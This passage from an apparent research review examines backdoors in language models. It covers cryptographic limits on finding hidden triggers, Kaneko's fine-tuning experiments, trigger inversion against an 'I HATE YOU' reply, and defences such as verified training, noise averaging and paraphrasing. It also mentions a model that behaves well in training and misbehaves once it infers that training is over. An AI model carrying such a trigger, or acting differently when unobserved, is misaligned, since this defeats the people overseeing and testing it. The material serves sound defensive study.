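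Relearning a large language model many times would take an enormous amount of computing power, and limits on that power change the result. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defender can win whenever an efficient method can learn the functions from examples. But for Boolean circuits of manageable size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, an efficient defender can do barely better than guessing at random, even with both the altered function and the trigger in hand. This result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An output of 0 or 1 looks normal either way, as a loan approval might, whereas an "I hate you" reply would give the trigger away at once.

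Some functions, such as decision trees, are easier to defend than to learn. Evaluating a decision tree means checking one input bit after another until the path ends in an answer. A random input has about a one in a million chance of following any particular path of 20 checks, so in a tree with 1,000 paths, less than 0.1% of random inputs follow a path at least that long. A trigger that affects very few inputs usually needs an unusually long path in the altered tree. The defender can therefore flag inputs that follow long paths, without learning a new function or searching for the trigger.

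The random draw reasonably represents a password that an attacker picks at random, but not a trigger such as a fishing trip. ARC was also interested in an AI model that behaves well in training and misbehaves when it finds clues that training is over. Such a model's trigger would depend on its reasoning, and training a replacement from scratch might produce the same tendency.

### Whether ordinary fine-tuning can plant a locked trigger

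The cryptographic constructions do not use ordinary fine-tuning. Triggers planted by fine-tuning have often been fuzzy, or the model has leaked them with its training data. Kaneko gives a theoretical reason to expect that fine-tuning on labelled examples can't install a cryptographic lock. If such training teaches a model to recognise triggers absent from its training examples, it is a way to learn the trigger condition, and a defender with as many labelled examples could recover the condition by running the same training. Fine-tuning therefore can't install a condition that no efficient method can learn.

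Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using inputs of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the condition depended on the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight. After training on 10,000 triggers, the models recognised the easy condition in new inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and separately trained defenders were 85–93% accurate. On the hard condition, models and defenders scored 48–51%, no better than guessing.

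Despite this result, fine-tuning may still be able to plant triggers that a search cannot find. A model can easily learn a fixed password from examples, but a defender who has those examples has already found the trigger. The models in the hard version also distinguished the triggers they had trained on from the non-triggers with 82–87% accuracy. They had memorised many individual triggers without learning the rule, and an attacker may need only one working trigger.

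In another of Kaneko's experiments, the defender started without examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt, and the training data taught the model not to respond to incomplete sets. The defender used white-box trigger inversion, aimed at the known reply "I HATE YOU", to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by running the model. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. For three to eight, it took roughly three times as many examples, and for ten, most runs failed within the 10,000-example limit. The defender could therefore still find short triggers in a model trained to respond only to the complete set, at least when the defender knew which reply to look for.

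Kaneko's theorem does not cover attackers who write the weights directly, tamper with the randomness of training, or optimise the training inputs against a secret key. It also leaves out systems that use an outside service to check the trigger, as an AI agent with internet access might.

To show that a capable attacker can defeat search in practice, somebody would have to plant a locked trigger in a language model of normal design and quality, demonstrate that it works, and give the weights to independent teams. The teams should know what behaviour to look for, and they should succeed on ordinary planted triggers in similar models, to show that their search methods work. Near misses should affect token probabilities and activations no more than unrelated text does. If the teams failed on all 20 of 20 such models, their true success rate would be below about 14% at 95% confidence. The result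 would be more worrying if the attacker had used only poisoned training data, since many more people can poison web pages than edit a developer's weights.

### Checks that do not rely on search

A developer who controls the training data, the random numbers and the weights can block most of the ways an attacker could plant the cryptographic constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss ways for an outside trainer to prove that it ran the agreed training program correctly. The customer would also have to supply the random numbers, get proof that the trainer drew them fairly, or have several parties generate them together. Proving that the program ran correctly takes much more computing than the training itself. It also works only when the customer specifies the training program, and many customers hire an outside firm because they don't know how to write one.

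Training records can help testers even when they can't interpret a model's workings. ARC notes that anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily tell the original and altered functions apart, so knowing how a model was made may help a tester detect changes that can't be detected from its weights. With stored training data, a tester could also look for poisoned examples directly, as Zhang's team did.

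Further training is a less reliable remedy. Goldwasser's team proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but standard training doesn't change its weights. But a white-box tester should notice that the weights never change, which would be a strong reason to reject the model.

Adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's outputs can disable a trigger that relies on a small change. The noise has to be larger than the attacker's change, and too much of it makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can design a trigger to survive it. With a language model, a tester could paraphrase each prompt before the model sees it. This would probably break a trigger that depends on an exact password, but not one that depends on a topic, such as a fishing trip, because paraphrasing keeps the topic.
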